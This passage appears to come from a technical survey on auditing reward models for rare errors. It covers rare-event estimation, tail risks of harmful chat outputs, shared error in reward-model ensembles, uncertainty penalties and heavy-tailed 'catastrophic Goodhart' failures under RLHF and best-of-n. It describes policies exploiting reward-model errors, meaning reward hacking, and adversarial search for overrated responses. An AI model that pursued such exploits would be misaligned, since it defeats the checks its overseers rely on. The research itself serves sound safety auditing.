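6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

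Multiplying a 40% share across fifteen stages gives 0.4^15, or about one in a million. Each stage needs only enough activations to estimate a probability near 40%.

If the random steps mix well, the product is right on average for the fitted distribution, but real activations may follow a different one. Some of the activations that the method reaches may not correspond to any text. The shape of the fitted tail can also greatly change the estimates. When Parulekar and Liu tested 12 tokens on hexadecimal inputs, the number of estimates that were at least a thousand times too low rose from 1 with the usual heavy-tailed distribution to 11 with a bell curve.

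### How the ranking depends on the cost of an underestimate

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, with a setting that controls how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. The table shows average losses for models with one, two and four layers. Losses in different columns are not comparable.

| Method | Roughly equal penalties | Heavier penalty for underestimates |
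|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,500 |
| Recombined activations | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,000 / 860 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225 / 443 / 707 | 84,000 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |

When the penalties for overestimates and underestimates are roughly equal, splitting does best. When the penalty for underestimates is larger, recombining activations does best because it tends to overestimate. The importance samplers, which led in the earlier comparison, now come last by a wide margin because some of their estimates are zero. Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug in the recombination method, which improved its results.

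An auditor looking for dangerous errors would probably accept some false alarms and choose recombination, which is also 300 to 400 times faster than splitting. Recombination tended to overestimate on these models, but nobody has proved that it does so elsewhere.

The advantage of splitting is also less certain than the table suggests. For an event with probability 10^−9, even 2^32 inputs contain only about four instances, so the "true" probability computed from them has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens with fewer than 20 instances, splitting no longer beat recombination at every model size under equal penalties. It still did better when they gave extra weight to the rarest remaining tokens. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds.

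### From single tokens to whole responses

An audit of a reward model concerns whole responses, which a language model samples at random. The closest test so far is *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), which estimated how often a chat model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. Such answers can be rare but still occur. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it wrote its single most likely response, but it answered 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random attempts.

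Angell and colleagues' proposal was the same model after activation steering, which alters a network's activations to change its behavior, in this case to make it refuse less. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but these differ more from the original model's own harmful answers, so the weights become more uneven. To reduce the mismatch, they mixed the steered and original models' probabilities at each token and switched back to the original model after the first few tokens. After the switch, the proposal and the original model assign identical probabilities to each token, so a longer response adds nothing to the KL divergence. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

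With 1,000 draws per request, the method's estimates mostly matched those from 10,000 plain draws. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

That comparison left out every request for which the 10,000 plain draws had produced no harmful answer, so estimates far below one in 10,000 have no independent check. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was five in a trillion. Harmful answers may be that rare, or the proposal distribution may have missed more likely ones. An ordinary rewording of the same request had an estimate of 0.15%, so a low estimate for one prompt is weak evidence that similar prompts are safe. Angell and colleagues used extreme-value fits to forecast the worst result over requests they hadn't tested.

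### What a reward-model audit would need

Importance weights are easy to compute for language models because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. An adversarial attacker can therefore serve as the proposal distribution if it is a language model whose token probabilities are available, but an attacker that exploits one flaw will miss the others.

Checking whether the event occurred is harder for reward models than in the single-token experiments, where a program could do it immediately. An auditor needs a trusted label for each draw to tell whether the reward model's score is wrong. Angell and colleagues had an automated judge label every response, and they list its mistakes as a possible source of error. They used the same judge for the plain draws, so the agreement between the two estimates supports the sampling method but doesn't show that the labels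 are correct.

On average, false flags inflate an importance sampling estimate by as much as they would inflate one from a random audit. In the example with 900 draws, about 810 are good responses with a weight of about 1.1 each, while each true error has a weight of 0.00001. Wrongly flagging one of those good responses as an error adds 0.12 percentage points to the estimate, over 1,200 times the true error frequency.

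An auditor can avoid most of this by counting only errors above a chosen score:

frequency of high-scoring errors = probability of a high score × share of high-scoring responses that are bad.

Importance sampling, or multilevel splitting with levels defined by the score, can estimate the probability of a high score without any labels. Labelers then judge only high-scoring responses. Suppose one in a million of the reference policy's responses scores in the high range, and 300 labeled responses from that range contain no errors. Then high-scoring errors make up at most one in 100 million of the policy's responses, with 95% confidence if the one-in-a-million estimate is right. This extends stratified sampling to scores that ordinary responses almost never reach.

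But the 300 responses must be a fair sample of everything in that range. If the proposal produces only long, flattering answers, the result won't cover high-scoring gibberish, and the estimated probability of a high score would be too low. None of these experiments tested the approach on a reward model.

### Reweighting toward the optimized policy

An auditor who already has labeled responses from the reference policy could also reweight them to estimate how often an optimized policy will err. For the optimum of KL-penalized training, each weight is proportional to e^(score/β), so the auditor could make this estimate before training begins.

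Importance sampling needs roughly e^D responses for its estimate to be of any use, where D is the KL divergence in nats. That is about 20 responses at 3 nats, 22,000 at 10 nats and 72 billion at 25 nats. Estimating a rare error precisely takes many more. A small sample is most likely to miss rare responses with very high scores, so it tends to leave out the errors that matter most.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested reweighting on real chat responses. It used Llama 3.3 70B's answers to 4,961 prompts to estimate the average quality of other policies, including a larger Llama model, the same model with different instructions, and a deliberately unhelpful one. GPT-5's ratings served as a proxy for true quality. The reweighted estimates ranked pairs of policies correctly only 38% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

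The weights were extremely uneven. Their effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative. For the three policies that really differed from the original, it was below 1% of the actual sample size. Landesberg and Narayan raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95% by smoothing the weights, but the ordering was still right only 47% of the time.

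They attribute the failure to poor coverage, but that explains only part of it. For each policy, they defined a region containing 90% of its own responses, based on how predictable they were under the policy. Only 19% of the original model's responses fell in the larger model's region. By their own formula, that shortfall would roughly double the standard error, but the standard error rose 24-fold. Most of the increase came from uneven weights inside the region.

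Smoothing couldn't supply the missing information. An effective sample size of 95% means that the standard deviation of the weights is only about 22% of their mean. When the weights are this close to equal, the estimate is close to the plain average over the original model's responses, whichever policy it is supposed to describe.

The experiment also casts doubt on the weights themselves. One of the policies was an exact copy of the original model with a different random seed, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100%, but it was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan suggest that differences in how software splits text into tokens, or randomness in the computing service, had corrupted the probabilities. Even small errors could cause a drop this large. If the log-probability of each token were off by an independent 0.05 nats, the effective sample size for a 500-token response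 would fall to about 29%.

Scoring new responses from each policy worked much better than reweighting old ones. Landesberg and Narayan used a cheap judge calibrated against a small set of GPT-5 ratings, and ranked 94% of pairs correctly. An auditor who can run the optimized policy should therefore label new responses from that policy instead of reweighting old ones. Before training ends, the auditor can't do this, and reweighting works only for policies that stay close to the reference policy.

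## Disagreement among ensembles of reward models

Nearly every audit described so far needs trusted labels, which are slow to collect and hardest to get right when errors are rare, but measuring disagreement between reward models does not. An engineer trains several reward models that differ in some random choice, such as the order of the training data, and has them all score the same response. Researchers call the group an ensemble and each model a member. If the scores differ widely, some members must be wrong, but if the scores agree, the members may all be right or all be making the same mistake.

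### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what averaging and disagreement each do to these mistakes. Once all members use the same scale, each member's score for a response is

score = true reward + shared error + individual error.

The shared error is the same for every member, and the individual error is different for each. If the errors are independent of one another and the ensemble has J members, then

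variance of the average score's error = Var(shared) + Var(individual)/J.

Disagreement is the mean squared distance between the members' scores and their average. Its expected value is

(J − 1)/J × Var(individual).

The second formula omits the shared error because that error moves every score, and so the average, by the same amount. Averaging therefore leaves the shared error at full size while shrinking the individual errors, and disagreement measures only the individual ones.

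Suppose the five members of an ensemble score a response 3.6, 2.6, 3.1, 2.5 and 3.2, and its true reward is 1. Their average is 3.0, which is 2 too high, but the standard deviation is 0.4. Another response also has a true reward of 1, and they score it 4, −2, 3, 0 and 0. This time the average is correct, but the standard deviation is over five times as large. An auditor who used disagreement to choose which responses to label would pick the second and miss the error on the first.

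The correlation ρ between two members' errors is the share of each member's error variance that comes from the shared part. It determines how many independent members the ensemble is worth:

effective number of members = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

If the errors of an ensemble's members have a pairwise correlation ρ of 0.5, averaging five members reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging 5/3, or 1.67, independent members would. A hundred members are equivalent to 1.98 independent ones, and no ensemble can exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Averaging five members reduces the standard deviation of the error by 23%, compared with 55% if their errors were independent.

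The effective number of independent members is an average over responses, so a rare shared error may barely change it. Suppose five members have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.1, so they are equivalent to 3.57 independent members. If a flaw then makes all five overrate one response in a thousand by 5, the correlation rises only to 0.12 and the effective number falls only to 3.36. Yet a best-of-1,000 draw includes such a response 63% of the time, and averaging the five scores removes none of the overestimate.

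### Why scores alone can't reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no statistic computed from the members' scores can identify the shared error. Each score is the sum of the true reward and that member's error. If we add any zero-average function of the prompt and response to the true reward and subtract it from every member's error, the scores stay the same. Their averages, correlations and disagreements therefore stay the same, even though the true reward and the shared error have changed.

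Suppose all five reward models in an ensemble score apologetic responses 2 points higher than other responses. People may like apologies that much, or all five models may have learned the same error. The scores would be identical in both cases, so an auditor can't tell which is true without outside information, such as trusted labels or an assumption about what shared errors look like.

When a stronger reward model stands in for labels, its own mistakes distort the measurement. If it underrates a response, every member of the ensemble appears to overrate that response by the same amount, which looks like shared error. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the average score's error had a true variance of 0.625, but measuring it against a noisy stand-in gave 1.63. Using two stand-ins with independent errors removed the distortion, but independence is hard to achieve with real models. Two reward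 models from different families, tested as stand-ins, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### Whether disagreement predicts error

Disagreement can be uninformative even about the individual errors that remain after averaging. If these errors are normally distributed with the same variance for every response, the average score is statistically independent of the scores' spread, so a response with wide disagreement is no more likely than any other to have a badly wrong average. Disagreement helps only if some responses are harder to score than others, so that both the members' errors and the error of their average tend to be larger on those responses.

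Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found only a weak link between an ensemble's disagreement and its error. They built ensembles by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained language model on people's comparisons of summaries. Each copy started with a different random final layer and was trained on a different random half of the data. They then used the ensemble to select 4,096 comparisons for training, picking those on which its members disagreed most. Reward models trained on these were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

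To find out why, they replaced the human labels with those of a model trained on all the data, so that they knew the correct probability for every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and reached its highest value, 0.36, with 42. They calculated that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too similar because all of them came from the same pretrained model.

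Bukharin and colleagues measured a similar relationship using two reward models trained with different random seeds on a gold reward model's labels. On the language model's ordinary responses, the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05, so disagreement was almost unrelated to quality. On responses from their adversarial attacker, the correlation was −0.70, so greater disagreement tended to go with lower quality.

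The second figure shows that extreme disagreement can be a good warning, but the sample favors that result because the attacker's training discouraged responses that both reward models overrated, which ordinary optimization does not do. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalizing disagreement throughout training may mostly add noise, since the reward models disagree too little on most responses for the disagreement to be informative.

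### Optimizing against an ensemble

Engineers can also use an ensemble as the reward itself. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores of five members: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The members shared a pretrained model and training data and differed only in random seed. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the true reward.

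In best-of-n with n up to 12,500, all three ways of combining the ensemble's scores beat the typical single reward model by up to about 30%. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people, the advantage grew to about 75%. The plain average then overoptimized, but the two cautious rules did not. In PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality.

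These results are encouraging, but random label flips are an easy test. Real labelers also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring longer answers, and every ensemble member learns those from the same data.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and looked directly for mistakes that ensemble members share. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times. They could then compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

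Ensembles did better when their members differed in pretraining and not just in fine-tuning. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n selection with the largest models beat the starting policy 90% of the time with the pretraining ensembles, 87.3% with the fine-tuning ensembles and 85.3% with single reward models. The winners were determined using a larger reward model, which had been trained on the same preference data and so could share the ensembles' errors. In reinforcement learning, evaluation with a separate language model that hadn't been trained on that data showed more overoptimization.

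Even when an ensemble's members had different pretraining, they shared some flaws. About 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data contained lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses did. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for summary quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement within an ensemble is a good sign of uncertainty on borderline cases but not on responses far from the training data, where every member may make the same extrapolation error.

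Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove a bias they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding more such members leads to the policy that is best for the biased average. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) saved compute by giving one network three output layers instead of training three networks. In PPO, this performed about as well as the full ensemble. The three separate networks may not have been very diverse either.

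More recently, Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for using five reward models. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test questions in school mathematics, and each rule chose one answer per question.

| Rule | Correct answers chosen, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE, which models influences shared by several judges | 11 |
| Plain average | 12 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
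| Average minus a disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Average weighted by estimated error correlations | 13 |
| Perfect choice | 44 |

No rule for combining the scores was reliably better than the plain average, and the three that beat it did so by one question. The test was too small to rule out an advantage of a few percentage points. But every rule picked a correct answer on far fewer than the 44 questions where one was available. Changing how the scores are combined evidently corrects few of the reward models' errors.

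Averaging all five members helped a little, raising accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the typical single member (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). In an earlier test with four reward models from three families, the effective number of members was only about 1.5. The true number could be higher, because that test used another reward model to measure quality, and noise in such a measure looks like shared error.

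### How much error models share

Larger studies of language models used as judges also find that the judges share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items was labeled by 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges. On preference comparisons from RewardBench, the nine were equivalent to 2.0.

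All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Some of these errors are debatable, because the human labelers disagreed on many items.

Disagreement was still informative, but auditing disputed items would be only a modest improvement over random sampling. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 91% of those. On the other 681 items, the majority vote was right about 63% of the time. An auditor who labeled 100 disputed items would expect to find 37 panel errors, compared with 28 in a random sample of 100 and nine among 100 unanimous items.

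Correlations between pairs of models also can't determine how often all models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and every pair's errors are uncorrelated. Two different patterns of errors fit this description. In the first, either none or exactly two of the models are wrong on each question, so all three never fail together. In the second, either exactly one or all three are wrong on each question, and all three fail together on a quarter of the questions.

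*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and finds that real models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. On a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted about eight (2.3%). With so few joint failures, a handful of faulty answer keys could account for much of the gap. Even so, an auditor who estimates joint failures from pairwise correlations may underestimate them, especially when the errors are rare, because rare errors barely affect the correlations.

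Choosing models from different families reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models judge whether simple claims were true. They read each model's verdict from its written answer and, using a simple classifier, from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher for those pairs.

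The reason is that joint errors depend on how often each model errs as well as on the correlation. If two models each accept a false claim with probability p, both do so with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p at 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Lowering p to 8% with the correlation still at 0.36 gives the same reduction. Replacing a member with a less accurate one from another family can therefore increase joint errors.

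### Finding some shared errors without labels

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without labels, that models share some errors. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about the false one, and two models that accept both share that error. This is consistent with the identification result because the logical relationship between the claims is outside information.

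Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The check therefore establishes a shared error rate of at least 6%, while the real rate is 10%. It misses the other four because, in each, at least one model rejects the true claim, and a model that accepts only the false claim looks as consistent as one that accepts only the true claim.

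In the tests, the check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written answers, after adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. It can miss nearly all the shared errors of models trained to answer such pairs consistently. A low result is therefore not evidence that shared errors are rare.

The check would need changes before it could audit a reward model that only ranks responses. If the two opposite claims are competing answers to one question, the reward model scores one higher, and a wrong choice produces no contradiction. An auditor could count responses above a chosen score as accepted, but the result would depend on that score.

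A trained detector can catch some of the errors that the consistency check misses. Gorbett and colleagues trained one to find false claims among those that two models had accepted, using labels and the models' activations. Given one false and one true claim, the detector ranked the false one more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar datasets but only about 65% of the time on new ones. Activations from one model worked as well as activations from both.

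### Uncertainty from a single reward model

A single reward model can also provide a measure of uncertainty, which saves the cost of running an ensemble. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the embedding, the list of numbers that a reward model computes for a response just before its final score. For a response with embedding e, the uncertainty is

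b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = λI + the sum of eᵢeᵢᵀ over all training responses.

Here b sets the overall scale, λ is a small constant that makes M invertible, and I is the identity matrix. The formula gives a high value when an embedding points in a direction that few training embeddings share. With λ at 1, a unit-length embedding has an uncertainty of about 0.01b if 10,000 training examples point in the same direction, and b if none do.

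Zhang and colleagues derive the formula from a bound on the gap between score and true reward. The bound assumes an infinitely wide network and includes an additional constant, so it doesn't guarantee a limit on a real reward model's error. In tests with a gold reward model, the uncertainty still increased as the gap between score and true reward grew during PPO.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead measure unfamiliarity by training a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on a language model's ordinary responses, which requires no labels. The small network makes larger errors on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward model's score and choose the response with the highest result.

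They trained the small network only on school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset and tested it on three sets of questions. The table gives each method's highest accuracy at any n, followed by its accuracy at n = 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
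| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the loss of accuracy on all three sets. On the two unfamiliar sets, however, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best, so the method may have looked especially good because the reward model was poor. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the reward model's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was wrong and lacked the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

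Versions of the small network that reproduced the features more accurately ended with lower accuracy at n = 512, because they also reproduced the features of unusual responses well and so no longer flagged them.

Both methods measure how unfamiliar a response is, so they can flag strange text that every member of an ensemble overrates. They can't flag a mistake that is common in the training data, because the matrix M contains the embeddings of the training responses but not their labels. If labelers consistently preferred long answers, a long answer would look familiar and its uncertainty would be low. Unfamiliar responses can also be unusually good, so a penalty on unfamiliarity may discard some of the best ones.

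### When to label the disputed responses

Disagreement is most useful for choosing what to label when the errors come from random differences between ensemble members, such as their initial weights or the order of their training data. Members with different pretraining disagree about more of their errors, so an auditor can find more errors by checking where they disagree. Very large disagreements deserve priority, since small ones gave almost no information about quality in the experiment by Bukharin and colleagues.

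The labels must come from outside the ensemble, because the ensemble's own labels can't correct a mistake its members share. Afrin and Shihab trained policies on prompts where the members disagreed most, but used the ensemble's average score to decide which responses were better. These policies scored slightly higher than policies trained on random prompts in all three runs, though the difference was within the margin of error.

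To estimate how often the reward model errs, an auditor also has to label responses on which the members agree. Suppose an ensemble gives high scores to 10,000 responses. Its members disagree about 1,000 of them, of which 300 are bad, and agree about the other 9,000, of which 180 are bad. Labeling 300 disputed responses would reveal about 90 errors, compared with about 14 in a random sample of 300. But the auditor would learn nothing about the other 9,000 responses, which contain more than a third of the errors. Splitting the 300 labels evenly between the two groups would reveal about 48 errors and allow the auditor to estimate the error rate in each.

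Disagreement becomes a worse guide to errors once engineers have used it to choose the responses. If they discard the 1,000 disputed responses, the error frequency falls from 4.8% to 2%. But the ensemble's members agree on all 180 remaining errors, so the auditor has to find them by labeling a random sample or by using information that the ensemble lacks.

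## The size of errors: tail shape and extrapolation

A bound on how often a reward model errs does not limit how large its errors can be. Most reward models have no maximum score, so one might overrate a rare response by 5 or by 5,000. How plausible the larger error is depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. Any other distribution is light-tailed. If the probability of an error above x is e^−x, errors above 20 are about 22,000 times rarer than errors above 10, but if it is 1/x², they are only four times rarer.

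### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. The paper treats the score as true reward plus error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy, but their average true reward is almost the same as the reference policy's.

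The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t, raise the total probability of errors above t to c/t, and leave all other relative probabilities alone. The average score rises by roughly c or more, because a fraction c/t of responses now have errors of at least t. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × log(1/P(X > t)).

With a heavy tail, log(1/P(X > t)) grows more slowly than t, so as t increases, the penalty approaches zero while the gain stays at least c.

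Suppose errors above x have probability 1/x². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses and average 2,000. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by 20 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the original policy. A policy that produces errors above a million 0.1% of the time raises its average score by 2,000 points, with a divergence of 0.02 nats. If true reward runs from 0 to 1, its average can change by at most 0.01 in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

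With exponential errors, the same method requires a large KL divergence. Producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of responses raises the average error by 10 points and requires about 10 nats. Producing errors above a million in 0.1% of responses raises it by 1,000 points and requires about 1,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that under any light tail, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average error.

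The recipe doesn't work with best-of-n either, because best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that if the tail of the score falls like e^(−x^θ), the score under best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), up to a constant. For θ = 1/2, a heavy tail, the bound is proportional to (log n)², which is 48 at n = 1,000 and 191 at n = 1,000,000. This limits how high the score can go, but the true reward may still not improve.

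### Why light tails need independence too

Light-tailed error is harmless in the long run if it is also independent of true reward. The KL-penalized optimum multiplies each response's probability by e^(score/β), which equals e^(true reward/β) × e^(error/β). When true reward and error are independent, the second factor changes the distribution of errors but not that of true reward. The policy therefore gets the same true reward as it would with a perfect reward model and the same β. If true reward and error are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and β is 0.5, the average score rises by 4, and the average true reward rises by 2.

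Kwa and colleagues conclude that if true reward has no maximum, it grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They state this for light-tailed error in general, but the result requires error tails that fall faster than every exponential. With exponentially distributed error, the average of e^(error/β) becomes infinite once the penalty weight β is small enough, and no optimum exists.

Independence is a strong assumption, and dropping it can ruin the result even when the error averages zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from the same paper, true reward follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Responses with true reward between −1 and 1 get errors with standard deviation 2, and all others are scored perfectly. About one response in 27,000 is a mediocre one that scores above 8, while a response whose true reward is above 8 occurs less than once in a quadrillion. Almost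 every very high score therefore belongs to a mediocre response, and the average true reward of the top scorers never exceeds 1, however high the threshold. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the best of the mediocre responses need the least luck.)

They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under optimization. Features that raise a reward model's error, such as padding, may also make the response worse.

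### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Errors this large seem easy to notice, but only if someone looks at the scores. An engineer who saw a score of 1,000 in a log where all the others lay between −10 and 10 would investigate. A person who read only a sample of responses would find that 99% or more were ordinary. Capping scores at 10 would remove the incentive to exploit such large errors. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents the problem, but warn that a cap can create errors of its own where true outcomes are heavy-tailed. In a trading program, capped rewards could not distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. A cap also leaves moderate errors in place, and a bad response at the cap ties with the best ones.

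Kwa and colleagues looked for such errors in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one built on Pythia 1.4B. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and computed the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the ratios of the largest values to a cutoff. If the tail follows a power law, the estimator settles at a steady value as the cutoff moves.

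The small model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the chat model's text looked close to a bell curve. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the results on the chat model's text because optimization starts from a language model, not from random tokens.

They also ran a gradient-guided search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. After 1,000 rounds, the best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's responses. The chat model's probability of writing that sequence was about e^−1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would raise its average score by only 0.02 points, and its KL divergence from the chat model would be more than 13 nats. With the same KL divergence, best-of-n could draw over a million samples per prompt.

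The evidence therefore tentatively points to light tails. Random samples of 30,000 contain little information about anything rarer than one in 30,000, and the search ran for only eight hours on one GPU. The nonsense attack described earlier, on a different reward model, found overestimates averaging more than 25 points, which is very large but far below the errors in the thousands that make the theorem's consequences dramatic. A light-tailed score also suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't guarantee one, because large errors could usually coincide with opposite extremes of true reward. Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

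Even with heavy tails, training might not end in catastrophic Goodhart. The policies in the proof are one of many families of high-scoring policies, and a training run has to sample a one-in-a-million response before reinforcing it. Kwa and colleagues think catastrophic Goodhart is more likely when engineers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. The policy can then keep raising its score by making its rare errors larger while its ordinary responses get worse.

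### Noise shape when true reward is bounded

In practice, true reward often has a maximum. For example, an answer to a mathematics problem can't be better than correct. Gui and colleagues worked out what happens to best-of-n in this case as n grows, assuming that the error is independent of the true reward.

Take responses that are either good (true reward 1) or bad (true reward 0). A score of s requires an error of s − 1 from a good response and an error of s from a bad one. If p is the probability density of the error, then

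log-odds that the response is good = log-odds before seeing the score + log(p(s − 1)/p(s)).

How much an extreme score reveals about quality depends on how quickly larger errors become less likely. Under a bell curve, each extra unit of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so an extreme score is strong evidence of a good response. Under a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, each extra unit reduces the probability by the same factor, so the evidence stops growing as the score rises. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so an extreme score carries almost no information about quality.

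The table gives the probability that a response with a given score is good, when half of all responses are good. In the last row, bad responses have noisier scores, so independence no longer holds.

| Error | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 62% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) | 64% | 75% | 68% | 55% |
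| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 if good and 2 if bad | 69% | 45% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |

As n grows, the winning score moves to the right along each row. With bell-curve error, best-of-n slowly approaches the best possible true reward. With Laplace error, it levels off, at 73% in this example. With heavy-tailed error, it eventually falls back to 50%, the same as a random choice. The best n is 11 in the third row, 5 with 1 degree of freedom, and about 23 with 5 degrees of freedom.

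The last row ends far below random choice, even though every error follows a bell curve and good responses score higher on average. This happens because extreme scores come mainly from the group with the widest spread, whatever its average. In the worst case of the simulation described earlier, true reward also ended below random choice. It fell by 1.94 between its peak and n = 512, out of a range of about 3.5.

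The simulations also show that the decline can come late. When the error followed a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which looks much like a bell curve, true reward was still rising at n = 512, although the theorem guarantees that it eventually returns to the average. A rare heavy-tailed component in otherwise bell-curve error also produces a late decline, and like any narrow defect, it is practically undetectable until n is large.

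### Good and bad responses compete in the tail

The pattern in the table's last row seems to be common. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six leading reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems were in mathematics and programming, so a program could check every answer. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect responses often had a larger variance.

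If both groups follow bell curves, the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

With means one apart and standard deviations of 1 for correct responses and 1.25 for incorrect ones, the formula puts the turning point at an n of about 3,000. If the second standard deviation is 1.2 instead, the turning point is about 268,000. A small error in measuring the spread can therefore change the prediction almost a hundredfold. The formula also gives only the approximate scale of the turn, not the exact best n.

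Yano and colleagues turned it into a stopping rule that needs no labels. The rule fits two bell curves to the scores of the responses drawn so far and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents the correct responses. It stops sampling if the lower curve is wider and n has passed the predicted turning point. With the reward model most prone to decline, the rule improved accuracy on the problems where best-of-n got worse and used far fewer samples.

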